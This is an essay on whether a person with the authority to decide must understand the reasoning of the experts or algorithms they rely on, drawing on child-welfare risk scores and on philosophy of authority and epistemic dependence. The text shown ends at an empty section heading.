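# The power to decide and the expertise to advise: must a decision-maker understand the reasoning of the system they rely on?

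## Deciding on advice one cannot follow

People with the authority to decide a question often depend on others for the knowledge they need. A judge who never studied chemistry relies on a forensic chemist's report to reach a ruling, and a patient consents to an operation that she could not justify to another surgeon. Ministers rely on scientists in the same way. Officials and clinicians now also use algorithms that produce a score or a recommendation from records, often without an explanation. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the person deciding needs only good grounds for trusting the adviser or must also understand the reasoning behind the advice.

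Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one large Colorado county sorts the calls. Teams of about five social workers, each with at least one supervisor, meet every weekday morning. They hear the allegation read aloud, look up the family's history, and decide together whether to send an investigator. About 30 percent of reports lead to an investigation. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

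During a field trial, the teams could also view a score from 1 to 20 for each child in some of these families. An algorithm computed the score, mostly from the household's past dealings with the welfare system. A higher score meant a higher predicted chance that the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. The workers knew what kinds of records the algorithm used and what the score predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child's score was high or low.

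Suppose the screen shows a score of 15. Whoever makes the decision (a team in this county, a single supervisor in some others) may send an investigator or close the report, but cannot reconstruct how the algorithm computed the score from the family's records. The algorithm has no authority to do either.

### Power and skill

The word "competence" can refer to either the power to decide or the expertise to advise. In law, a court is competent if it is entitled to settle a dispute, regardless of how skilled its judges are. In ordinary speech, a competent surgeon is one who operates well. A person can have either kind of competence without the other. A new health minister has the power to approve a vaccination programme even if she knows no immunology, while a surgeon who retired last month still has her expertise but is no longer allowed to operate.

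Exceeding a power is different from using it badly. If state law requires the county to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse and an official closes the report, she has exceeded her power, even if the child turns out to be safe. If the law leaves the report to her judgement and she wrongly closes it, she has used her power badly, but the decision was hers to make.

Authority to decide is the recognised right to settle a question for oneself or others, whether or not one knows the most about it. What grounds that right is a separate problem. Expertise is being much better than most people at getting right answers within a field. The decider holds the authority and receives the advice. The adviser is the human expert or algorithm whose output informs the decision.

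Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which has used a similar tool since 2016, divides these roles among several people. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed a process at the county's office in which a call screener gathers information, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), state law lets the county choose whether to investigate or dismiss the reports on which staff use the tool. A score of 18 or more makes investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagrees must follow a procedure to override it, that is, to decide against the adviser's recommendation. Staff followed the automatic flag in 61 percent of cases over two years, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny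 Family Screening Tool* (2019). The arrangement has spread to Northampton County, where supervisors decide with such a score beside the case records, as Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) describe in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*.

Deference means accepting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it, rather than because of the reasons for it. An official who sends an investigator simply because the screen shows a risk score of 20 defers. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. In one of only two cases where a high score changed the outcome, a team had decided against investigating, saw a score of 16, and went back to the evidence. One worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of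 the child's lacerations. The team then had its own reason to investigate, but someone who saw only the score and the final decision could not distinguish this from deference.

### Opacity that training would cure, and opacity that it would not

A process is opaque when the person relying on it cannot follow its steps. Zednik (2019) stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that opacity is therefore relative to a person, so a process may be opaque to an official but clear to a statistician. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in writing about computer simulations, where, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, there are more relevant computational steps than a human can follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists the causes of opacity in machine learning that Jenna Burrell later identified: deliberate concealment, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and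 mathematics that works in too many dimensions at once to fit human styles of reasoning.

The Colorado score looks like a black box from the meeting room, yet its mathematics is simple. The designers considered more complicated methods and chose a logistic regression because it ran faster. Such a model gives each fact about the household a value x and a weight b, and adds up the products:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

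It then turns the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the tool assigns that probability to one of twenty bands. The designers used a variant called LASSO, which penalises large weights during training. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, so fewer facts affect the result. With patience, someone who had the weights and the family's data could reproduce the 15 in a spreadsheet.

The official cannot follow the system's reasoning because of obstacles that people could remove. Grimon and Mills report that the full list of facts considered for the model is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county prevents disclosure of the ones selected. Training is also limited. In Douglas County, which used the same kind of model with 460 predictors, caseworkers had a mandatory three-hour course that left out the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials.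 *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) found that workers in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about the system they were using.

No course would do the same for a large neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of adjustable connections. One difficulty is the number of connections. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who could in principle understand such a machine but cannot work through them all. A deeper difficulty is that a network constructs its own internal features from the data, and according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), these may have no clear meaning even for specialists in the subject. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that how the network learned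 what it did remains opaque even to researchers with full access to the learning mechanism. Humphreys uses the term "essential" opacity for a process whose relevant steps a given person could not possibly know.

It matters which of these applies, because "nobody can understand it" is a convenient thing for an agency to tell a parent. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that claims of it should not be taken at face value. The Colorado tool supports this warning, since its users could not see inside it because of a short training course and a confidentiality agreement.

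### Five things the official might understand

Even once opacity is defined, "understanding the reasoning" behind the 15 is ambiguous. It can mean knowing how the system works inside, what the reasons are for this output, what the output means and where it applies, what evidence there is that the system is reliable, or which value choices its designers built into it. An official can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

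Knowing how the system works inside would mean knowing the formula above, which facts have non-zero weights, and what those weights are. This knowledge is the same for every family.

The reasons for this output are whatever raised one family's score to 15, such as earlier reports or a sibling's time in foster care. People who aren't given these reasons guess at them. The Douglas County caseworkers decided that the tool had inflated a score "probably because of the alcohol". Others expected high scores where a parent had a criminal record, although the model contained no data on this. They had looked up that history themselves minutes earlier, so it was natural to assume that the tool had it too.

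Officials misread what the output means more easily than one might expect. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, though the score sounds high. A 20 meant a 48 percent chance, so even the highest score left removal slightly less likely than not. In Douglas County, a 20 meant 35 percent. Both tools displayed the percentages, but workers in both places talked only about the score. One Douglas County caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

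An official also needs to know where the output applies. The Colorado model does not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reaches the state's servers. A child with no history may therefore score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate anyway. An official who knows that the score leaves out the allegation will use it better in such a case than a colleague who has memorised the model's weights but forgotten this omission.

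People can gather evidence that a model is reliable without examining how it works. The developers trained the Colorado model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, and it reaches an AUC of 0.76. This means that if we randomly pick one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher risk about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. But removal is the agency's own decision, so a model could predict it well and still miss harm to children. Grimon and Mills therefore compared the scores with hospital records that the developers did not have, and found that children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This is better evidence than the AUC alone, but it concerns children in general and does not show whether this score of 15 is a mistake.

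People can understand how a system works without being confident in its results. In the staff survey reported in Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), most call screeners understood how the score works, but only half were confident that it assesses risk accurately. The doubters worried that it could not take into account a family's individual circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

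Value choices are the easiest item to overlook, since they reach the official as part of a calculation. Someone chose to have the Allegheny tool predict removal to foster care, on the ground that it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Someone also chose how to present a household. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report to the agency concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score. Under the county's rules, the eldest child's score puts the whole household in the high-risk group, and investigation becomes the default. The rule is defensible, since staff have to assess every child in the home, but it is a policy about whom to investigate. An official could follow every step of the calculation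 without noticing that someone had chosen that policy.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

The phrase "the reasons for this output" is also ambiguous. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, whether or not they were good reasons, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act and so help to justify it. An algorithm has no motives, so its "motivating reasons" can only be whatever produced the output.

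Suppose four earlier reports about the family account for most of its score of 15. The official then learns that all four came from a former partner in a custody dispute, and that investigators found nothing each time. The reports still explain the score, but they are no longer much of a reason to investigate. A teacher's account of fresh bruises, on the other hand, may fully justify a visit to a family whose score nobody can explain. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary rule for allocating donor organs, which is simple and fair except that it marks patients down for driving a red sports car. People distrust the rule because they can see how it works. Babic and colleagues also argue that people can trust a reliable model with a good justification even when nobody can explain it, but that conclusion needs more support than the distinction between explanation and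 justification provides.

Engineers have written programs, of which LIME is one of the best known, that generate after-the-fact explanations for models too complex to read. Babic and colleagues illustrate LIME with Steve, whose loan application a black-box model has rejected. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Steve's application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Steve might then learn from the formula that a higher income would have got him the loan. Stacey, whom the same model also rejected, may get a formula with different weights, because each formula approximates the model only for applications similar to the one being explained.

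SHAP, another such program, uses a method from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. In Babic and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice books, her ride costs 10 and adding Bob costs 10 more; if Bob books, his ride costs 15 and adding Alice costs 5 more. Each person's share is the average of their two amounts, so Alice pays 7.50 and Bob pays 12.50. SHAP treats the facts about a case as the passengers and the prediction as the fare.

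Either program may tell the official something useful, such as which change in the facts would have moved the score. But the formula that LIME reports is a second model, built after the first had finished, and a fair division of a fare is no record of the route. The explanation may fit the output and still misdescribe how it arose. The caseworkers who blamed the alcohol were doing much the same by hand, with nothing to check their guess against. (For a regression like the Colorado tool none of this is necessary: each weight times its value is the actual contribution to the sum.)

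Many arguments about whether deciders must understand their advisers concern different items on the list of five. Babic and colleagues observe that people rightly trust paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works. Their point is about inner workings, and a doctor who prescribes the drug still has to know what dose will damage the liver. A mother who demands to know why the agency chose her family wants the reasons for one output, and an AUC of 0.76 does not provide them. If the county published every weight in its model, she could check how her family's score was calculated, but she might still object that foster care was the wrong thing to predict.

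## What gives a person the right to decide

The mother who objects that foster care was the wrong thing to predict may also ask who gave the county the right to choose. Most philosophers now think that knowing more does not by itself give someone the right to decide. If it did, the people who built the model might have a stronger claim than the supervisor, because they know more about predicting removals, and the supervisor might have a stronger claim than the mother, having seen more reports of abuse. Philosophers disagree about why knowing more is not enough, and their reasons bear on how much a decision-maker has to know.

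### The general, the householder and the bootmaker

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor called the Stranger questions a young man about what sets a ruler apart from other skilled people. An orator knows how to persuade a crowd, but the Stranger assigns the decision about whether the city should persuade people or force them to a separate art that governs rhetoric. Likewise, a general knows how to fight, but generalship serves another art that determines whether to fight or make peace. The true ruler decides when others should do this work and does none of it himself.

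Plato thinks deciding whether to fight is also an art, the highest one, and that very few people can learn it. A modern reader could take this as a defence of ministers who know no immunology, but it is nearly the opposite. Whoever has the art may rule with or without laws, and with or without the citizens' agreement. The Stranger compares such a ruler to a doctor who breaks the written rules to force a patient to do something for the patient's own good. He says nothing could be more unjust than for this patient to accuse the doctor of lacking skill. The young man agrees too quickly. The Stranger never considers that a patient could fully accept the doctor's skill and still complain that the doctor had no right to use force.

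He is more cautious about actual cities. He observes that a state, unlike a beehive, has no natural head whom everyone immediately recognises as superior. People doubt that anyone deserves such power, so they rely on written laws instead, which he ranks second best.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers the objection to popular government that, just as only doctors can judge doctors, only people with knowledge should elect officials or hold them to account. One of his replies is that ordinary people together may judge as well as the experts do, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner one person pays for. Another is that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. A guest judges a feast better than the cook does, and the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, even without knowing how to build one.

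The householder's claim also rests on knowledge, though of a different kind from the builder's. It fails where the user cannot tell a good result from a bad one. A patient knows whether her knee still hurts, but she cannot know from experience whether a daily pill prevented a heart attack she never had. Child protection is a harder case because the person with the most at stake may be a two-year-old who cannot judge the result.

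Aristotle also says that the power to judge belongs to the court and the assembly, not to the individual juror or member. A juror has this power because he sits on the court, and he loses it when he goes home, however wise he is.

In *God and the State*, the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who was hostile to nearly all authority, writes that he defers to the bootmaker about boots and to the architect or engineer about houses and railways. But he lets none of them impose anything on him. He consults several, compares their advice, and follows their directions for as long as this seems necessary to him. In *What is Authority*, a newer translation of the same passage, he reserves a right of "criticism and verification". He accepts influences "of fact, but none of right".

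Bakunin also imagines an academy of the best scientists, moved only by love of truth, writing a country's laws. He calls this a monstrosity because science is always incomplete and power would corrupt the academicians. He adds that people who obeyed laws out of reverence for a science they did not understand would be living like brutes. Yet he doesn't understand bootmaking either, and admits that he can grasp only a small part of human knowledge. The bootmaker is harmless because the customer can leave without buying his boots.

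Bakunin's view works well for decisions that affect only the person who makes them. It gives no guidance to a county that must decide whether to investigate a family against its wishes. Bakunin rejected the authority of both elected legislatures and academies, so he had no account of how anyone could rightly make that decision.

### Being an authority and being in authority

In 1973 the political theorist R. B. Friedman named the two kinds of authority that Plato had combined. Someone who knows a great deal about tides is *an* authority on them, while a harbour master is *in* authority because her position lets her open and close the port. Expertise, as defined earlier, makes a person an authority, but having the authority to decide means being in authority.

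People believe someone who is an authority, whereas they comply with someone who is in authority. A soldier can carry out an order he thinks is foolish, but he cannot believe a forecast he thinks is false. Friedman also saw that the two relations arise from different circumstances. People put someone in authority because they disagree about what to do and need the matter settled, so the losing side can comply without changing its mind. To treat someone as an authority, people must already accept that there is something to know and that this person is better placed to know it.

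Expertise and the power to decide often go together. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of the head of a fire department, who has the power to command because she knows so much about fires. But a more experienced firefighter who happens to be visiting the town does not gain the power to command the crew. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, explains why by distinguishing expertise as a reason to obey someone from expertise as a reason to appoint them to a post whose authority has some other basis. If the rules reserve a post for the wisest candidate and the selectors mistakenly pick someone else, the person they picked still has the authority, though the wisest candidate has a grievance.

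Some philosophers reject the distinction between the power to decide and the expertise to advise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd treats political authorities as experts on the duties that people already have. On that view, a law is a kind of advice. This is plausible for a law against assault but less so for one about which side of the road to drive on, because there is nothing for an expert to know until people have settled on a side.

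### From expert to boss

The American philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" asks Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*. His target is epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, and he sets out the case for it as three claims:

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
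2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than the rest.
3. Their better knowledge justifies their having political authority over the rest.

Many democrats reject one of the argument's first two claims. According to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), some treat political answers as mere matters of preference, and others hold that everyone knows the answers about equally well. Estlund accepts both claims. He argues that if no decision were better than another, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, which are perfectly fair and much cheaper. People find this absurd because they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than a coin.

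Estlund denies the third claim, and his argument has two premises. The first is that nobody has authority over other people without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious points of view do not qualify, but many mistaken ones do. The second is that the claim that a particular group is wiser is never acceptable to every qualified point of view. So a group's wisdom, even if real, gives it no authority. In his example, even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, this would not by itself make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

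The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a 2006 debate that a majority also bosses people. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (2006), published by the online magazine Cato Unbound, that he had never denied that bosses could be legitimate, only that "because I know best" is enough to make them so. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that Estlund's phrase still sounds much better than "because there are more of us". In the later book Estlund concedes that a majority rules over the minority in each vote. But he holds that unequal voting rights also make the same people formally and permanently subject to the same others, and that this extra subjection needs its own justification.

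*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post, discusses an article in which Jason Brennan defends epistocracy without committing the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from expertise. He agrees that expertise entitles nobody to rule, just as a nutritionist has no right to dictate what other people eat. But he claims that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. On this view, uninformed and irrational voters should lose the vote, even though better-informed voters have no special right to it. Many people will dislike that conclusion, but the structure of the argument is useful because it suggests that knowledge may be a condition of keeping a right to decide even if it can't create one.

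Estlund has good reason to say that "she knows best" does not by itself entail "she may decide". Being the best driver in the car, for example, does not entitle a passenger to grab the wheel. His explanation is more disputed. Viehoff reports that critics doubt whether there is any principled way to separate qualified from unqualified points of view. The explanation also depends on reasonable people disagreeing about who the experts are, and sometimes they agree. No sensible sailor doubts the tide tables, yet the harbour master decides whether to close the port, not the people who calculate the tables. Reasonable disagreement therefore can't be the only reason that expertise does not give someone the right to decide.

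### Raz's case for obeying those who know better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the best reason for thinking that knowledge can confer authority after all. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, revisits a principle from his earlier work called the normal justification thesis. One person has authority over another, according to this thesis, if the other would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives then take the place of her own weighing of the reasons for and against acting. (Some philosophers have extended the idea from action to belief, where it goes by the name of preemption.)

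Superior knowledge is only one way to meet this test. Drivers at a crossroads avoid collisions better by obeying a police officer, even if she knows nothing that they don't. But knowledge is sometimes enough. Viehoff imagines a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. She already has a duty to help save a life, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to fulfil it, so she ought to do what he says because he says it. His medical knowledge did not create her duty, and if she had no reason to save this person, his orders would not give her one.

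Raz's thesis appears to give the better-informed adviser the right to decide in cases where most people would want the decision to stay where it is. If a supervisor would send investigators to the right families more often by treating every score of 18 or more as an order, she seems to have reason to treat it as one. Similarly, a patient would usually follow her own medical reasons better by doing whatever her doctor recommends.

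Raz replies with the independence condition, which limits the thesis to matters on which it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself. Choosing a spouse is a typical exception. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose better than most people do, but people would still have good reason to choose for themselves. The condition is plausible, but it doesn't specify which matters are exceptions. Whether someone counts medicine as one will depend on whether they already believe that patients should decide about their own treatment.

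The condition also does little for officials. A supervisor's making up her own mind has no value when it leaves a child unprotected whom the score would have protected. A better defence of her role is that the law instructs her to decide the report herself, and this instruction is one of the reasons that already apply to her. If she obeyed the score blindly, she would fail to comply with that reason, however accurate the score was. This defence holds only as long as the instruction stands. A legislature could make the score binding instead, and if the score did better on everything that mattered, Raz's thesis would count in favour of the change.

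People can benefit from obeying an expert only if they can find one, which is the problem raised by Plato's beehive. Viehoff argues that a person must usually be considerably more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter herself. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that how reliable she must be at finding experts depends on how often impostors are wrong. Suppose she would get 70 answers in 100 right by herself and a real expert would get 90. If impostors were always wrong, she would need to pick the real expert more than about 78 percent of the time (0.70 ÷ 0.90) to do better by obeying. If impostors were right half of the time, she would need to pick the real expert only more than half of the time, because 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

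Viehoff's condition has more force on moral questions. He says he cannot make shoes but can tell who makes good ones, because judging whether shoes fit takes a different skill from making them. But when he assesses someone's past moral judgements, he has only his own moral views to check them against. Citizens with different views will therefore pick different moral experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all. This matters for algorithms too, because even a score that predicts removals accurately does not settle the moral question of whether a 14 percent chance of removal justifies sending an investigator to a family's door.

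### The patient, the minister and the official

In 1993 the High Court in London heard the case of a man known as C, a patient with schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon recommended amputating the leg below the knee. The surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15 percent, and on those odds the recommendation was sound, but C refused. He falsely believed that he had had a great career as a doctor. The court nevertheless found that he could understand and remember the relevant information, believe it, and weigh it in making a choice, and it forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent. Other treatment had by then removed the immediate danger, but his right to refuse did not depend on that.

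C did not know more than his surgeon. A patient has the right to refuse an amputation because it is her body and her life, and Raz's independence condition exists to protect this sort of decision. C may have known better what losing a leg would mean to him, as Aristotle's householder knows what it is like to live in the house. Patients often do know this better, which gives doctors reason to ask them. But a patient who was wrong about how well she would adapt to an amputation would still have the right to refuse it.

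So a patient's duty to be informed is slight. The court tested C's ability to take in and weigh what he was told, and did not require him to study vascular surgery. A patient may also decline the details and ask the doctor to do what he thinks best. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, observes that people who follow a doctor's advice let the doctor decide for them, though the doctor has commanded nothing and "doctor's orders" is only a metaphor. The doctor's duty to inform is heavier. According to Estlund, a doctor's right to perform procedures comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from expertise, and consent means little if the doctor has hidden what the patient was consenting to. If a patient has small children, her sister may rightly tell her that she ought to listen more carefully, but the patient keeps the right to refuse even if she doesn't listen.

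A minister who approves a vaccination programme decides for millions of other people, so she cannot base her right to decide on the value of running her own life. An elected minister has an authorisation that voters gave, directly or through a parliament, and can take back. She does not literally have the consent of the governed, the traditional ground of her right, because most people, as Estlund notes, never consented to the government that rules them. Landa and Pevnick (2019) caution that even a good defence of citizens voting directly on laws would not automatically extend to representatives. Between elections a minister holds power that other citizens lack, which is close to the kind of relationship that Estlund wanted equal suffrage to avoid. If anything justifies that power, it is in large part that she must explain herself and can lose her job.

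Her duty to be informed follows from having to explain herself. She should know what the programme is expected to achieve and for whom, how confident her scientists are, what harm it might do, and which alternatives they rejected. She does not need to be able to check their immunology. Voters did not choose her for that, and she has people who can. But if she chose to vaccinate schoolchildren before their grandparents, "my scientists told me to" would not be an adequate answer, because the order of priority was hers to decide. (Max Weber and Jürgen Habermas disagreed about how cleanly a minister's choice of ends can be separated from the specialists' choice of means.)

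The official's right to decide comes from her post, since she is not deciding about her own life and nobody elected her. Allegheny County's call screeners may well know a family's file better than the supervisor who decides. If the county moves the supervisor to another department, the power passes to her successor. As Viehoff puts it, the authority derives from the office and its place in the wider system, and anyone else who filled the office would have the same authority.

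An official must therefore do what her post requires. C could have refused the operation without opening the surgeon's report, but a supervisor who closed files unread would fail at her job even if every child turned out to be safe. She has to know the limits of her power, the considerations the law requires her to weigh, and the facts of the case in front of her. She also can't give the decision away as freely as a patient can. A patient who asks the doctor to choose is giving away her own decision. The supervisor holds her power on behalf of the agency and the families it deals with, so she needs a rule that permits her to let someone or something else decide.

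The minister and the supervisor therefore need to understand different things about the same risk score. The minister, who sets the policy, should be able to defend the choice to predict removal to foster care instead of, say, injury. The supervisor can't change that choice, but she should find out who made the earlier reports about this family, and why. She should also know that the score already takes those reports into account. Otherwise she may count them twice, once when she reads the file and again when she sees the score of 15.

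## When it is reasonable to rely on a human expert one cannot follow

A health minister need not be able to check her advisers' immunology, but it is harder to say why it is reasonable for her to believe their vaccine works. She has not seen the evidence, and she might not understand it if she did. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends such beliefs, but philosophers still argue about that defence.

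### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Applied to the minister, his argument has four steps:

1. The immunologist has good reasons to believe that the vaccine works, because he has studied the trials and knows what they show.
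2. The minister has none of this evidence. She did not run the trials, could not have run them, and may be unable to assess or even understand the results.
3. She does have good reasons to believe that the immunologist has good reasons. She knows, for instance, that he has carried out the long and systematic inquiry that the question calls for.
4. So she has good reasons to believe that the vaccine works.

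Someone might accept the first three steps but reject the fourth because they think only first-hand evidence makes a belief rational. Hardwig replies that people would then become less rational as their society learned more, because each would hold more and more beliefs they could not check. He calls the minister's condition epistemic dependence, meaning that she has good grounds for her belief only because someone else has the evidence for it.

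Hardwig thinks a conscientious minister who read up on immunology to judge for herself would usually become less rational. With enough talent she could stop relying on any particular expert, but if she tried to do without all of them, her beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". She may raise objections, and one of them may be devastating, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is. She may even have to accept that an objection fails when it still seems good to her.

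Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then examined millions of photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 charmed ones. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had called for it. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

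Hardwig claims more than his argument needs when he says that the minister's reasons are evidence only that the immunologist knows what he is talking about, not that the vaccine works. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues against this "no-evidence thesis", and in the ordinary sense of "evidence" he is right. If immunologists who call a vaccine effective are usually correct, one of them saying so makes it more likely that the vaccine is effective. The thesis would also mean that most of the 99 physicists lack evidence for most of their own result. The rest of Hardwig's argument still holds, because the minister's reasons would be worthless if nobody had run the trials.

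### The doctor and the quack

The oldest objection is to the third step. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone ignorant of medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Asking the doctor about knowledge in general will not help, because a doctor's subject is health and disease. The examiner has to judge whether what the doctor says about health is true and whether his treatment is correct, which takes medical knowledge. So only a doctor can recognise a real doctor, and the people who most need one lack the knowledge to do so.

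Hardwig concedes much of this. He says a layperson who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. He suggests asking other experts, as when a patient asks her family doctor which cardiologist to see. He thinks that even if she ends up with a lesser expert, that person's opinion will be better than her own. He is right about lesser experts, but a quack's opinion would not be better than hers, and her family doctor might be a quack too.

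A patient's family, like Aristotle's householder, can often judge the result of a doctor's treatment by whether the patient recovers. Socrates overlooks this when he assumes that an outsider can judge neither a doctor's words nor his treatments.

Goldman (2001) develops this reply in *Experts*. He considers a novice who has to choose between two apparent experts who disagree. The novice does not share either expert's reasons, but may have separate grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better. Goldman looks for these grounds in five places: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

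### Listening to the arguments

When two experts disagree, a novice can rarely judge their arguments directly, because only specialists can assess many of the premises and the experts dispute how well those premises support the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. To use it, the novice has to distinguish a real answer from one that only sounds good, and Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

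Grundmann, in *Experts*, describes a German television debate from January 2019 that shows the danger of judging experts by how they come across. The guests disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides in city air were harmful at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, had argued that if they were, smokers would die within months, because they inhale vastly more. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly, with figures and references to countless studies. Both men were professors, and Köhler came across slightly better. But Wichmann had researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, Köhler had not, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with Wichmann. A viewer could have learned this from a quick online search.

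Grundmann concludes that skill in argument deserves hardly any weight. That seems right for a television audience, but a minister is better placed because she can put the same written questions to both experts and give them a month to reply, which removes much of a quick speaker's advantage.

### Counting experts

Köhler's paper on nitrogen oxides also carried the signatures of 113 other people, most of them doctors. How much such support is worth depends on whether the signers would have refused to sign a mistaken paper.

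Suppose a minister thinks it as likely as not that a drug works. Dr X says that it does. Experts like X say this about 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. The minister's odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1 (0.80 ÷ 0.20), a probability of 80 percent. Then Dr Y agrees with X. To take account of this, she multiplies the odds by a second ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X said yes and the drug works) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X said yes and the drug fails)

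If Y studied the drug separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 4, and the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94 percent. If Y repeats whatever X says, Y would have agreed whether or not X was right, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent, no matter how many others also copy X. Goldman proves that Y's agreement adds nothing even if Y doesn't always follow X, as long as Y is just as likely to go along with X's mistakes as with X's correct opinions. If Y instead reads X's work critically, and would endorse 90 percent of X's correct claims but 50 percent of the mistaken ones, the odds reach 7.2:1, or about 88 percent.

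A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose Dr X and ten copiers say that the drug works, while two independent experts, each as reliable as X, say that it doesn't. The first group gives odds of 4:1 in favour and the second gives 16:1 against. Together, they give the minister odds of 4:1 against the drug.

To use this evidence, a novice has to know how the experts came to agree, which is hard to find out. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that good scientists rely on one another all the time, and that the right amount of reliance varies by field. Biologists who accept the theory of evolution partly on trust are not guilty of groupthink, but an outsider may struggle to explain how they differ from scientists who merely follow the crowd.

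Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copying could sometimes be informative. If Dr Y follows Dr X because she has watched him be right for twenty years, the minister can learn something about X from her agreement, even though Y never looked at the drug.

### Credentials and interests

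In that case Y is appraising X, and Goldman treats credentials as appraisals of the same kind. A university that awards a degree tells outsiders that its examiners found the candidate competent. The novice has to know how reliable the university's judgment is and which subject the degree was in. Credentials are also evidence of past competence. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

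Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of studies on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. The gap is a good reason for caution, although it may arise partly because companies choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Checking for interests helps less when both experts have something to gain. It can fail altogether when a whole field shares a bias, because any colleagues the novice asks for a second opinion will share it too. Finding no conflict of interest proves little, since an adviser with nothing to gain can still be ignorant.

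### Eclipses and brake pads

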